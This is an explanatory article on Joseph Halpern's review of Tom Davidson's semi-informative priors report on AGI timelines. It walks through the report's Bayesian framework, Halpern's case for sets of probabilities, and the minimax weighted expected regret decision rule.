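# Joseph Halpern's review of Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors report on AGI timelines

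## The forecast that Halpern was asked to review

In March 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a long report by its researcher Tom Davidson on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Davidson (2021) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%. Open Philanthropy released the report with reviews by outside academics and Davidson's reply to each. One reviewer was Joseph Halpern, a Cornell computer scientist who had spent his career on reasoning about knowledge and uncertainty. He objected less to the 8% estimate than to Davidson's decision to give a single number.

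Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Either a single system with all these abilities or a collection of narrower systems working together would count.

### Author, reviewer and questionnaire

Davidson also wrote Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds, meaning how fast AI would improve as it neared and passed human ability, which Trent Kannegieter later reviewed on the forum LessWrong. Halpern taught at Cornell from 1996, chaired its computer science department from 2010 to 2014, and died on 13 February 2026, aged 72. According to the Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026), he told a Princeton economics seminar that he had a doctorate in mathematics, called himself a computer scientist, and was speaking to economists about a subject that mostly philosophers study. His best-known paper, written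 with Yoram Moses, analysed what the separate parts of a computer network can know, and know that the others know. It won the Gödel Prize and the Dijkstra Prize, according to Computational Complexity's *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joseph Y. Halpern* also credits him with basic tools for reasoning about belief, causality and uncertainty, which are more relevant to his review of Davidson's report.

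Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast because it funded technical and policy work on the risks of advanced AI. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra was already building a forecast by estimating how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and when somebody could afford it. Davidson instead took the outside view, which sets aside the details of a project and asks how long comparable projects have taken. He asked readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how many people worked on AI, how much computation they used, and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what that person should believe in 2021. The target year of 2036 came from Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who in 2016 had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at more than 10%.

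The reviewers worked from a draft. Halpern's questionnaire linked to a file of *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* marked "external/public draft 1", and Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* is dated 9 December 2020, more than three months before the report came out. The questionnaire asked Halpern to summarise the argument, to say whether another range would have seemed more appropriate, to name missing considerations, and to raise any major issue that Open Philanthropy should address before publication. A second part listed particular claims for him to dispute. Davidson mentions three academic reviewers but thanks four people: Halpern, the economist Hanson, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote their review jointly.

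### Laplace's rule and what is wrong with it

The method starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows nothing about the universe except that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a Bernoulli trial, an attempt that either succeeds or fails, with the same chance of success each time. The observer begins by treating every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k sunrises and no failures, the probability of another sunrise is (k + 1)/(k + 2). This equals the fraction of successes in the record if one imagined success and one imagined failure are added before the first day.

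For AGI the record consists entirely of failures. Historians of the field usually date it to a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, which gives 64 failed years by the end of 2020. With the two imaginary observations added, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails, the chance in 2022 is 1/67, and so on down. The chance that all sixteen years to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

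since everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036.

The flaw shows when there are no failures yet. The rule then gives a probability of 1/2, so someone applying it at Dartmouth would have put a 50% chance on AGI within a year and 91% on AGI within ten. Ambitious research seldom succeeds that quickly. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion to the full text, Davidson attributes the error to how much the rule leaves out, since it would give the same forecast for building a ladder to the moon. Starting too high also makes the forecast too high after 64 failures. The forecast also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each month counts as a trial instead of each year, the ten-year figure rises from 91% to 99%.

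### Davidson's formula

Davidson kept Laplace's reasoning and made the starting point adjustable. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/s).

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number s, which Davidson called virtual successes, determines how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2, s = 1. The formula comes from a beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves for expressing uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters start at s and s(N − 1), which gives an average of 1/N. Each failure adds one to the second parameter, so after n failures the average is s/(sN + n), which is equal to the formula above.

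Take Davidson's preferred values, N = 300 and s = 1. The chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. The chance that all sixteen years fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379, which leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. (The 4% is the chance over the whole sixteen years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, mistakenly gives it as the first-trial probability, which is a third of one per cent.)

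With s = 1 and one trial a year, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a sixteen-year figure of 16/(N + 79). That is 1.5% for a first-trial probability of 1/1000, 8.9% for 1/100, and 20% for Laplace's 1/2. Even a more optimistic starting point would hardly raise the figure above 20%. Sixty-four years of failure therefore limit how high the forecast can go, but they don't make a low forecast much lower. Davidson concluded that past failure tends to keep the probability by 2036 below about 15%, but cannot by itself justify a figure under 5%. Within this framework, anyone who says 1% must have thought before research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

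The choice of s matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. The estimate then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to only 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson found ten too rigid and a tenth too volatile, and recommended values between 0.5 and 1. In the worked case, moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Where the inputs come from

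The remaining value, N, can't be derived from a theorem, so Davidson estimated it using four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Such fields have a good record over decades, and he thought the chance of achieving AGI in the first fifty years of effort should be at least 5%, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or more.

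Other comparisons led to lower estimates. If AGI would transform work and society, it belongs with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and events of that size are rare. Even after allowing for the faster pace of modern technology, Davidson derived an upper bound of about 1/130 from this class. He also checked the method against the other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. A high first-trial probability for each of them would predict implausibly many breakthroughs, so he capped the figure at around 1/100. Notable mathematical conjectures had the best data, with roughly a 1/170 chance that an open one is resolved in the next year of research, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI and gave this class the least weight. He combined the four comparisons by judgement and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central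 value.

These calculations treat each calendar year as one trial, regardless of how much research is done in it. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions. One bases trials on the growth of research. A typical field adds about 4% to its researchers each year, so he scaled the trials to give such a field one a year. AI was growing at about 11% by his preferred measure, the number of peer-reviewed papers, so it got between two and three trials a year. This adds past failures as well as future chances of success, but the forecast probability still roughly doubles.

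Davidson's remaining definition of a trial is based on growth in compute, the amount of computation used for the largest AI system to date. He estimated the first-trial probability in several ways. In one, he assumed that a 1% increase in research contributes as much to AI progress as a 5% increase in compute, a ratio he drew from OpenAI's measurements of progress in image recognition. In another, he assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time a single system has used as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, about 10^24 operations. In a third, he replaced that benchmark with the computation performed over all of animal evolution, about 10^41 operations. For his central forecast, he assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and that spending on the largest system would reach $1 billion.

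The table gives the resulting probabilities of AGI by 2036. The low column combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with slow growth in research and compute, and the high column combines 1/100 with fast growth.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

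The forecast also depends on the date from which failures start to count, for which Davidson mostly used 1956. Starting in 2000, about when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, removes most of the failures and raises the high figures to between 12% and 28%. Starting in 5000 BC changes the forecast less than one might expect, provided that ancient years count as small fractions of a trial because technical progress was slow.

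### From many rules to one probability

Davidson called a complete set of inputs an update rule because it gives a probability of AGI for every future year and a way to revise that probability as failures occur. He called the forecast a semi-informative prior if historical comparisons and common sense guided the choice of inputs. By this stage he had many of these priors, and they differed by a factor of ten or more.

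Davidson combined the update rules using a hyperprior, which is a set of weights over the rules. Each rule starts with a weight that reflects its plausibility before any evidence, and Bayes' theorem then adjusts the weights. Suppose two rules start with equal weights, and one gave a 50% chance of reaching 2020 without AGI while the other gave 25%. AGI did not arrive, so the odds shift to two to one and the weights become 67% and 33%. The forecast is the average of the rules' predictions under the revised weights. For later dates, the calculation keeps adjusting the weights, because each additional year without AGI would count against the rules that gave AGI a higher chance of arriving by then. Halpern objected to this averaging and to the single probability it produces.

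The central estimate initially gives 30% weight to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never exist. The weight on impossibility grows with each failed trial, but slowly when the first-trial probability is low. For example, if it starts at 20% alongside a single calendar-year rule with N = 300, it reaches only 23% by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%.

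Davidson's published estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). The ends of each range are his low and high estimates, each of which combines several input choices that push the result in the same direction. They are not statistical confidence limits. Halpern's questionnaire gave about 7% for 2036, with a range of 1% to 17%. A small recalculation or a change in rounding could explain the difference between the central figures, since the published report gives its central result as 7.5% in one table and 7.3% in a footnote.

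### What the forecast leaves out

Davidson intended the 8% as a starting point, to be adjusted up or down using evidence from AI research. The method ignores how capable current systems are and how fast they are improving, which many people consider the most important evidence. He expected this omission to make his near-term figures too high, since he judged the systems of 2020 to be far from AGI. A reader who felt sure that AGI would not come by 2025 could count the years until then as further failures, which would lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

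The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic, as Davidson acknowledged, since AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. He tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. After about fifty years, these models gave yearly probabilities within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain, so someone who could say in 2020 that three breakthroughs were still missing would get a different answer.

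The result depends mainly on the choice of inputs, which Davidson repeatedly called subjective. He set the hyperprior's starting weights by intuition. Reviewers proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, but he did not work out what those would imply. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his first-trial probabilities by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more, and Open Philanthropy put a calculator online so readers could enter their own.

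## Halpern's objections to the draft

Halpern called the draft the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would be developed, and he found its central question completely clear. Asked in the questionnaire whether a figure other than 7% would be more appropriate, he answered that 7% was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he had very little confidence in any number of this kind. He also wrote that he would not bet money on the conclusions.

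Halpern asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on AGI arriving "within the range of years" that the method suggested. This misdescribes the draft, which gave a range of probabilities for one fixed year. But Halpern was right that Davidson had not said how confident he was in the range, and Davidson's reply did not answer him. In the published version, Davidson calls the range of 1% to 18% a "large confidence interval" but gives no confidence level.

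Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2036. Someone who puts the probability at 8%, and cares only about the average payoff, should buy the ticket at any price below $8 and sell it at any price above. Someone who cannot choose between probabilities from 1% to 18% might buy only below $1, sell only above $18, and decline to trade in between. Halpern's reluctance to bet is closer to the second attitude, which a single figure of 8% cannot express.

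### Two coins with the same probability

Halpern's main technical objection was to representing uncertainty about AGI with a single probability measure, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He compared a coin we know is fair with one whose bias is completely unknown. If we must give a single probability of heads for the second coin, symmetry suggests 1/2, the same as for the first. We then can't tell from the probabilities that we know the first coin's bias but know nothing about the second's.

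A single probability measure can distinguish the fair coin from the unknown one over a series of tosses, though not on a single toss. Suppose we treat every possible bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, as Laplace did with the sunrise. The chance of two heads in a row is then 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the fair coin. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another is 11/12 for the unknown coin and still 1/2 for the fair one. For a bet on the first toss, however, anyone who maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) will value the two coins equally.

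Davidson's formula represents confidence in the same way, through the number of virtual successes. Two forecasters who start with the same first-trial probability but different confidence in it will reach different estimates as failures accumulate. Davidson connected the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class of equally difficult projects, we could be confident about its difficulty and should use more virtual successes. He used few because he had several classes that differed from one another. The framework therefore includes a degree of confidence, but the headline probability does not show it.

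Halpern acknowledged that Davidson had partly addressed the problem by considering a set of update rules and placing a hyperprior over them. He objected to then using the hyperprior's weights to combine the whole set into one probability, because this loses the information about confidence. The objection is too harsh in one respect, since the weights remain in the model after the averaging and each further year without AGI changes them.

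Davidson argued that the weights given to competing theories have to change in response to evidence. Suppose that a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and that someone gives each theory a weight of 50% and never revises it. This person thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound. But they also give each press a 25% chance of a sound, so their chance of silence on the first three presses is 0.75³, or 42%. These beliefs are inconsistent, because permanent silence cannot be more likely than three silent presses. Halpern did not dispute this, since he too wanted a weighted set of probabilities whose weights respond to evidence.

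For AGI, however, the surviving weights are of little practical use, because a year of failure is much weaker evidence than a coin toss. Two forecasters can have very different reasons for nearly the same forecasts. One might be sure that the first-trial probability is 1/300, while the other initially gives equal weight to 1/100 and 1/1000. With calendar years as trials, the first gets 4.2% for AGI by 2036, and the second gets 4.4%, a weighted average of 8.9% and 1.5%. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2036, after eighty years of failures, their forecasts for the following sixteen years will be 4.1% and 4.0%.

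Halpern's objection holds for anyone who has to make a choice now, and Davidson accepted this version of it. He replied that combining the probability measures was a "non-trivial decision" and is appropriate only for someone who plans to maximise expected utility. Halpern preferred minimax weighted expected regret, a rule that keeps the measures separate until the moment of choice. A reader who rejects the averaging can recover much of the set of measures from the published tables, which give separate results for each definition of a trial.

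### Considerations that nobody had listed

Halpern could not name an important consideration that the draft had missed, but he was willing to bet that there were some, which he called "unknown unknowns", after Donald Rumsfeld. He suspected that Davidson had thought of more factors the longer he worked on the problem: first calendar time, then research effort, then computing power. He guessed that ten clever people in a room would come up with others.

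The reviewers' suggestions give Halpern some support. Besides ancient ambitions, they proposed comparing AGI with hard business problems, or with the time between the first idea of a technology and a working version, as from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. They also suggested defining AGI as the automation of 90% of today's jobs, or as some milestone in the growth of the world economy. Davidson listed these suggestions only in a footnote.

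Considering another factor can change the estimate substantially. For instance, switching from calendar years to compute more than tripled Davidson's central estimate. Davidson made no explicit allowance in his published range for factors he had not thought of.

Davidson agreed that the report probably left out considerations of this kind, and replied that readers should treat it as "just one perspective" on when AGI would arrive. That is a fair description of the number but doesn't change it, and Halpern didn't explain how to change it either. He asked for a way to show how the forecast dealt with unknown unknowns, and for a set of probabilities instead of one. A set has the same gap, since nobody can add a probability measure for a consideration nobody has thought of. A forecaster could widen the set or hold back some weight as a precaution, but would have to guess how much.

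Davidson's model does something similar by giving weight to AGI being impossible and by using distributions with long tails. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, there is a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. Both features allow for AGI being harder than expected, but an overlooked consideration could equally bring it closer.

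### A chance of success that changes

Halpern's other serious concern was that the chance of developing AGI would not stay constant. If AGI needs three successive breakthroughs, he wrote, the model's inputs will need recalculating after each one. The chance could also change if a government hostile to AI research came to power, or if one country appeared to have made a major breakthrough and another attacked it to stop it from getting AGI first. Halpern knew that Davidson had discussed a more dynamic model, but thought the problem deserved more attention.

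Davidson's reply to the review did not address these scenarios, so the answer here comes from his report. He first modelled AGI as several separate goals, each with its own semi-informative prior. To make the comparison fair, he kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because a project with many parts is very unlikely to succeed in its first years, which leaves more of the fixed 25% for later years.

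Halpern thought the number of parts mattered less than their order. In Davidson's sequential models, researchers could complete at most one step per trial. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stayed below the simpler model's for about fifty years and then overtook it. The models' later agreement to within a factor of two depends on not knowing how many steps remained in 2020.

Halpern's example adds the information about progress that Davidson's observer lacks. An appendix to the report includes a calculation for someone who knows that three independent breakthroughs are still missing, all of which researchers have sought since 1956. Even if each began with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2, each would now have only a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and the chance of all three would be 0.8%. The model also assumes that success with one step reveals nothing about the difficulty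 of the next, so its forecast for three remaining steps would be the same even if researchers had already completed 997 others. Davidson's answer therefore works for the observer he chose to describe, who hears nothing about progress in AI, but not for anyone who follows the research and can recognise a breakthrough.

The framework can represent some of the political events. Where trials depend on the growth of research, a government that slowed the field would reduce the number of trials. With Davidson's central inputs, the forecast is 7.9% if the number of researchers grows by 11% a year and 3.2% if it grows by 3%, although these figures assume a constant growth rate from 1956 onward. A year without research does not count as a trial, so if a war ended AI research at the end of 2027, the calendar-year forecast would fall from 4.2% to 1.9%. To use such figures, however, a forecaster must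 also estimate how likely the war is. The model does not link that likelihood to AI progress, whereas in Halpern's scenario the attack comes when one country seems close to success.

Davidson also defended his result more generally, arguing that his inputs determined it and the choice of probability distribution mattered little. His argument concerned the curve showing how likely it seemed in 1956 that AGI would first arrive in each later year. Given the same view of how hard AGI is, any reasonable curve has to start at about the same height and eventually fall, which Davidson argued leaves little freedom over the years from 2020 to 2036. He tested this by supposing that the probability for each year never declined from its starting level. The forecast rose from 4.2% to 5.3% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 8.9% to 16% with 1/100. The model with several goals covered curves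 that start low and then rise. In all these cases the forecast changed by less than a factor of two.

Davidson wrote in the draft that if the collection of distributions was "adequate", it did not matter that they came from an unrealistic assumption. Halpern asked what "adequate" meant and how anyone could tell. Davidson replied in a note beside the comment that a different collection, with its parameters chosen in a similar way, would not change the results by more than a factor of two. That definition is clear, but it makes the adequacy of the distributions depend entirely on the argument about the factor of two.

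Davidson called that argument inconclusive. He had analysed only a few kinds of sequential model and had worked mostly within one framework. He also recognised an exception for distributions that made AGI unusually likely or unlikely between 2020 and 2036, though he thought nobody starting from deep uncertainty could justify one. Halpern's examples of a hostile government and a pre-emptive attack are reasons one period might differ from another, and a forecaster in 2020 could have had evidence about them that nobody had in 1956. A factor of two is also a wide margin for a forecast of 8%, since it allows anything from 4% to 16%.

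### Growth, conjectures and missing literature

Halpern found it strange that the draft described the number of AI researchers as growing at a constant exponential rate in "equilibrium". He pointed out that if this continued, there would eventually be more AI researchers than people. Davidson edited the passage for clarity. In the published report, he accepts that growth of 11% a year cannot last, and he lowers the rate to about 4% after 2036 in his projections to 2100. The objection matters little for the main forecast. One of Davidson's sources counted 22,400 publishing AI researchers in 2019, and at 11% a year that number would take about 120 years to pass the present world population. By 2036 it would be only about 130,000.

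Halpern and Davidson also disagreed about mathematical conjectures. Davidson had given this reference class little weight because resolving a conjecture is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. Halpern accepted the premise but thought the data were still evidence of how often breakthroughs of any kind occur. Relying on conjectures alone would have raised the calendar-year forecast from 4.2% to 6.4%, a smaller effect than that of switching from calendar years to research or compute. Davidson kept the class and its low weight. Halpern added that the probability of a breakthrough depends heavily on what one counts as a breakthrough, which was partly why he wanted a set of probabilities.

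Finally, Halpern thought that Davidson should have compared his method with earlier work on similar problems. He mentioned the Doomsday Clock, which represents the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' judgement of how close humanity is to catastrophe, and philosophers' attempts to estimate how long the universe will last. The published report does address a common shortcut in arguments of the second kind, which is to assume that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Davidson warned that this usually gives too short an answer, because it repeats the mistake in Laplace's rule. For example, it implies that a month-old building will probably stand for only about another month.

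Halpern also believed that economists had studied the likelihood of breakthroughs, and cited a paper that he said used "other families of priors". *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (Rodríguez Navarro and Brito, 2018) does not fit that description. It is about judging the research of countries and universities. Breakthrough papers are too rare to count in most places, so it estimates their frequency from papers that are merely well cited. It divides the number of an institution's papers in the world's most-cited 1% by the number in the most-cited 10%, then raises this ratio to the fourth power to get the probability that one of the institution's papers will be in the top 0.01%, the paper's usual threshold for a breakthrough. An institution at the world average has a ratio of 0.1 and a probability of 1 in 10,000. A ratio of 0.15 makes the probability about five times as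 high.

Rodríguez Navarro and Brito's method cannot predict when a technology will arrive. Some papers will always be in the top 0.01%, however little a field achieves that year, and they used no prior probabilities over dates. But they used ordinary research as evidence about rare successes, while Davidson counted every year before AGI as a failure, whatever researchers had achieved in it. This difference supports Halpern's concern about successive breakthroughs.

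*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) comes closer to what Halpern was asking for. It measured how many attempts it took to set each new record in nine fields, including superconducting materials, Formula 1 and AI benchmarks. In all nine, the waits were heavy-tailed: very long ones were far more common than they would be if every attempt had the same known chance of success. Most attempts fell within a few long periods without a record. Davidson's model is compatible with this pattern because he treated the chance of success as unknown. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI first arrives in a given trial eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of trials. The 2026 paper found that the probability of a long wait falls as an inverse power of its length, with an exponent between two and three. But researchers can measure the waits between records because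 records are broken repeatedly, and AGI has no earlier cases.

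## Halpern's decision rule and Davidson's reply

Halpern's "major concern" was the purpose of the forecast. He did not find the probability of AGI by 2036 very interesting in itself. He argued that people want an estimate of likelihood so that they can make decisions, and that the big gap in the draft was that it never discussed how to use the estimate. Maximising expected utility is the obvious rule with a single probability measure, but the right rule is much less clear with a set of measures.

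Halpern added that the estimate need not be a probability. In *Weighted Regret-Based Likelihood* (2015), he had proposed a meaning for "more likely" when a weighted set of measures represents the uncertainty.

### Minimax weighted expected regret

Halpern recommended minimax weighted expected regret (MWER), a rule he had devised with Samantha Leung, also at Cornell. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung 2013) explains it with a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, the fall broke one cupcake; if they are fifteen feet high, it broke ten, which is more than the client will tolerate. The robot can carry on, go back for a new batch, or stop and count the damage before deciding, which lowers its payoff by 4,999 units of utility. The regret of an action is the gap between its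 payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances.

| Action | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Regret, 1 broken | Regret, 10 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Count | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The action that maximizes expected utility is very sensitive to the probabilities here. If the two heights are equally likely, counting is best. If ten feet is 51% likely, the robot should carry on, and if fifteen feet is 51% likely, it should go back. Halpern and Leung saw no good reason to choose any of these probabilities for a robot that has no idea how high the stairs are.

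MWER starts from a set of probability measures, each with a weight between 0 and 1. At least one measure has weight 1, and the weights need not add up to 1. To assess an action f, one calculates its expected regret under each measure Pr, multiplies by that measure's weight α, and keeps the largest result:

R(f) = max over all Pr of [α(Pr) × Σ Pr(s) × regret(f, s)],

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. The rule chooses the action with the smallest R(f). If both heights have weight 1, R is 10,000 for carrying on, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for counting, so the robot counts.

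When evidence arrives, each measure's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, and all the weights are then scaled so that the largest is 1. Suppose a passer-by truthfully tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake broke and about 0.35 if ten did, so the weight on ten falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of carrying on drops to about 3,900, and the robot now carries on. Without weights, the news would make no difference, because one measure would still give probability 1 to one broken cupcake and the other to ten.

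MWER always agrees with expected utility when the set contains only one measure. It also approaches expected utility as evidence accumulates if the observations come from a stable process, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Halpern and Leung warn against this way of updating if the coin's bias might change between tosses.

By Halpern's own account, AGI fits that condition badly, because he expected breakthroughs, governments and wars to change the chance of success. Convergence is slow even in Davidson's model, where the chance is constant. If first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 both start with weight 1, sixty-four years of failure reduce the weight on 1/100 to only 0.65. Halpern allowed for this in his review, writing that evidence might never make the decision maker more certain and that MWER accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

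### Davidson's reply and his example

Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis because he often found it easier and more persuasive to make the simplest points first. Comparing decision rules would also have required a much more ambitious report that set out the actions people could take about AGI and the value of each for different arrival dates. He thought this would be exciting further work.

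Davidson was right that no rule can choose an action without payoffs. But this also supports Halpern's complaint, because a probability of 8% is not enough to decide what to do until somebody supplies the payoffs.

Davidson then worked through a small example, in which someone decides whether to invest in AI safety research.

| Action | Payoff, AGI near | Payoff, AGI far | Regret, AGI near | Regret, AGI far |
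|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Five probability measures have equal weight. On one of them AGI is certainly near, and on the other four it is certainly far. Averaging them gives a 1/5 chance that AGI is near, so investing has an expected utility of 3/5, against 1 for not investing. Someone maximising expected utility would therefore not invest. Someone using MWER would invest, because the largest expected regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing.

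Davidson suggested that MWER may favour preparing for AGI where expected utility does not, if preparation is very important on one reasonable view and the stakes are lower on other views of similar weight.

The example applies the rule correctly, but the result is sensitive to the weight given to the "near" measure. The following calculations are not Davidson's or Halpern's. If the "near" measure has a weight of w and the others keep a weight of 1, the largest weighted regret of not investing is 2w, so MWER switches to not investing once w falls below one half. The number of "far" measures makes no difference. With ninety-nine of them and one "near" measure, all equally weighted, the average probability that AGI is near would be 1%, and MWER would still favour investing.

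The example also depends on each measure giving "AGI is near" a probability of 0 or 1, whereas Davidson's update rules give nothing like certainty. The estimates in the draft that Halpern reviewed ran from 1.5% to 28% for AGI by 2036, including those that counted failures only from 2000. If "near" means by 2036, Davidson's payoffs are kept, and every estimate has equal weight, the largest expected regret is 0.985 for investing (from the 1.5% estimate) and 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 for not investing. Both rules now favour not investing.

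The rules can still disagree if safety research is worth more. If the payoff is V instead of 3, MWER favours investing when 0.28 × (V − 1) exceeds 0.985, or V above about 4.5. Expected utility at 8% favours it when 0.08 × V exceeds 1, or V above 12.5. Between those values, MWER favours investing and expected utility does not. Part of this gap comes from the weights, since the draft's twelve estimates average about 12% when weighted equally, rather than 8%. At that average, expected utility would favour investing from a V of about 8.4.

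In this choice, MWER gives the same answer as expected utility with a probability of 22%, whatever the payoffs. Whenever there are two actions and two states, MWER is equivalent to expected utility with a single probability, which depends on the largest weighted probability of each state. Here those are 0.28 and 0.985, so the equivalent probability is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.985). For a simple decision about whether to prepare for AGI, Halpern's rule therefore also uses a single probability, but calculates it from the ends of the range instead of the average.

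That number depends heavily on which measures are in the set. Adding an estimate of 50% with full weight would raise the largest regret of not investing to 1.0 at Davidson's original payoffs, just enough to make MWER favour investing. Halpern and Leung criticised unweighted sets for drawing a sharp boundary between the measures that count and those that don't. Weights soften that boundary, but a forecaster still has to justify the weight given to the most extreme estimate.

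### Options that nobody chooses

Under MWER, unlike under expected utility, the preference between two actions can depend on what else is available. Halpern and Leung show this by giving the robot another option, with twice the gains and losses of carrying on. Before the passer-by's news, the robot preferred counting to carrying on. The new option raises the largest regret of counting to 14,999 but leaves that of carrying on at 10,000, so the robot now prefers to carry on. It does not take the new option, whose largest regret is 20,000.

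The same thing can happen with a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2036. Using the draft's range with equal weights, someone who can only buy the ticket or decline will buy it at $20. If they can also sell such a ticket at $20, the largest expected regret is $39.40 for buying, $44.80 for selling and $36.80 for doing neither, so they do neither. They will make the same choice at any price between about $18 and $28. This resembles Halpern's own reluctance to bet, but it occurs only when selling is possible.

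Halpern and Leung accept this dependence but prove that a new option can reverse the ranking of two others only if the new option would be the best choice in at least one state of the world. This is a reasonable defence for someone who regards a missed opportunity as a real loss, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about what happens.

Sequences of decisions raise a related problem. Halpern and Leung describe a diner who is allergic to either MSG or basil, doesn't know which, and must choose between a Chinese and an Italian restaurant. The plan with the least regret is to go to the Chinese restaurant and order plain rice. Once the diner is there, the Italian restaurant is no longer an option, and when it is dropped from the comparison, stir-fry has less regret than rice. The diner therefore abandons the plan without having learned anything.

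The diner could foresee this and rule out the plan, but Halpern and Leung left open which options should then count towards regret. Their follow-up, *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015), lets the options used to measure regret differ from those still available. If the diner keeps counting the Italian meal, rice remains the best order. Funding AI safety over many years would involve the same issue, since each commitment closes off others.

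### Should probabilities be sharp?

Some philosophers reject sets of probabilities altogether. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for every claim. Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%, and they know they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be irrational to refuse both. Yet many decision rules for sets of probabilities permit refusing both, because each bet is attractive at some probabilities in the range and unattractive at others.

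In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replied that Elga had made the case only against a permissive rule, which allows any action that is best on at least one measure in the set. Elga had also assessed each bet without considering how the person would respond to the other. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) then conceded that at least one rule escapes the argument. Someone who always chooses the action with the highest minimum expected utility, and foresees their later choice, will take both bets. The same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

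The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the broader defence that sets of probabilities could be a good model of belief even if there were no good decision rule for them. This is little help to Halpern, who wanted a set of measures for making decisions.

MWER passes Elga's test. With equal weights across the range, the largest expected regret for Bet A is $8 if the person accepts and $13.50 if they decline. For Bet B, the figures are $9 and $12, so the person accepts both bets.

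But Elga also objected to rules that set exact betting prices. If the evidence is too vague to determine a probability of rain, it is odd for it to determine exactly what a bet on rain is worth. MWER sets an exact price whenever the only choice is to take a bet or leave it. Under MWER, a ticket paying $100 if it rains is worth about $47 for Elga's range. There is a range of prices at which the person declines to trade only when other options are available, as with the AGI ticket.

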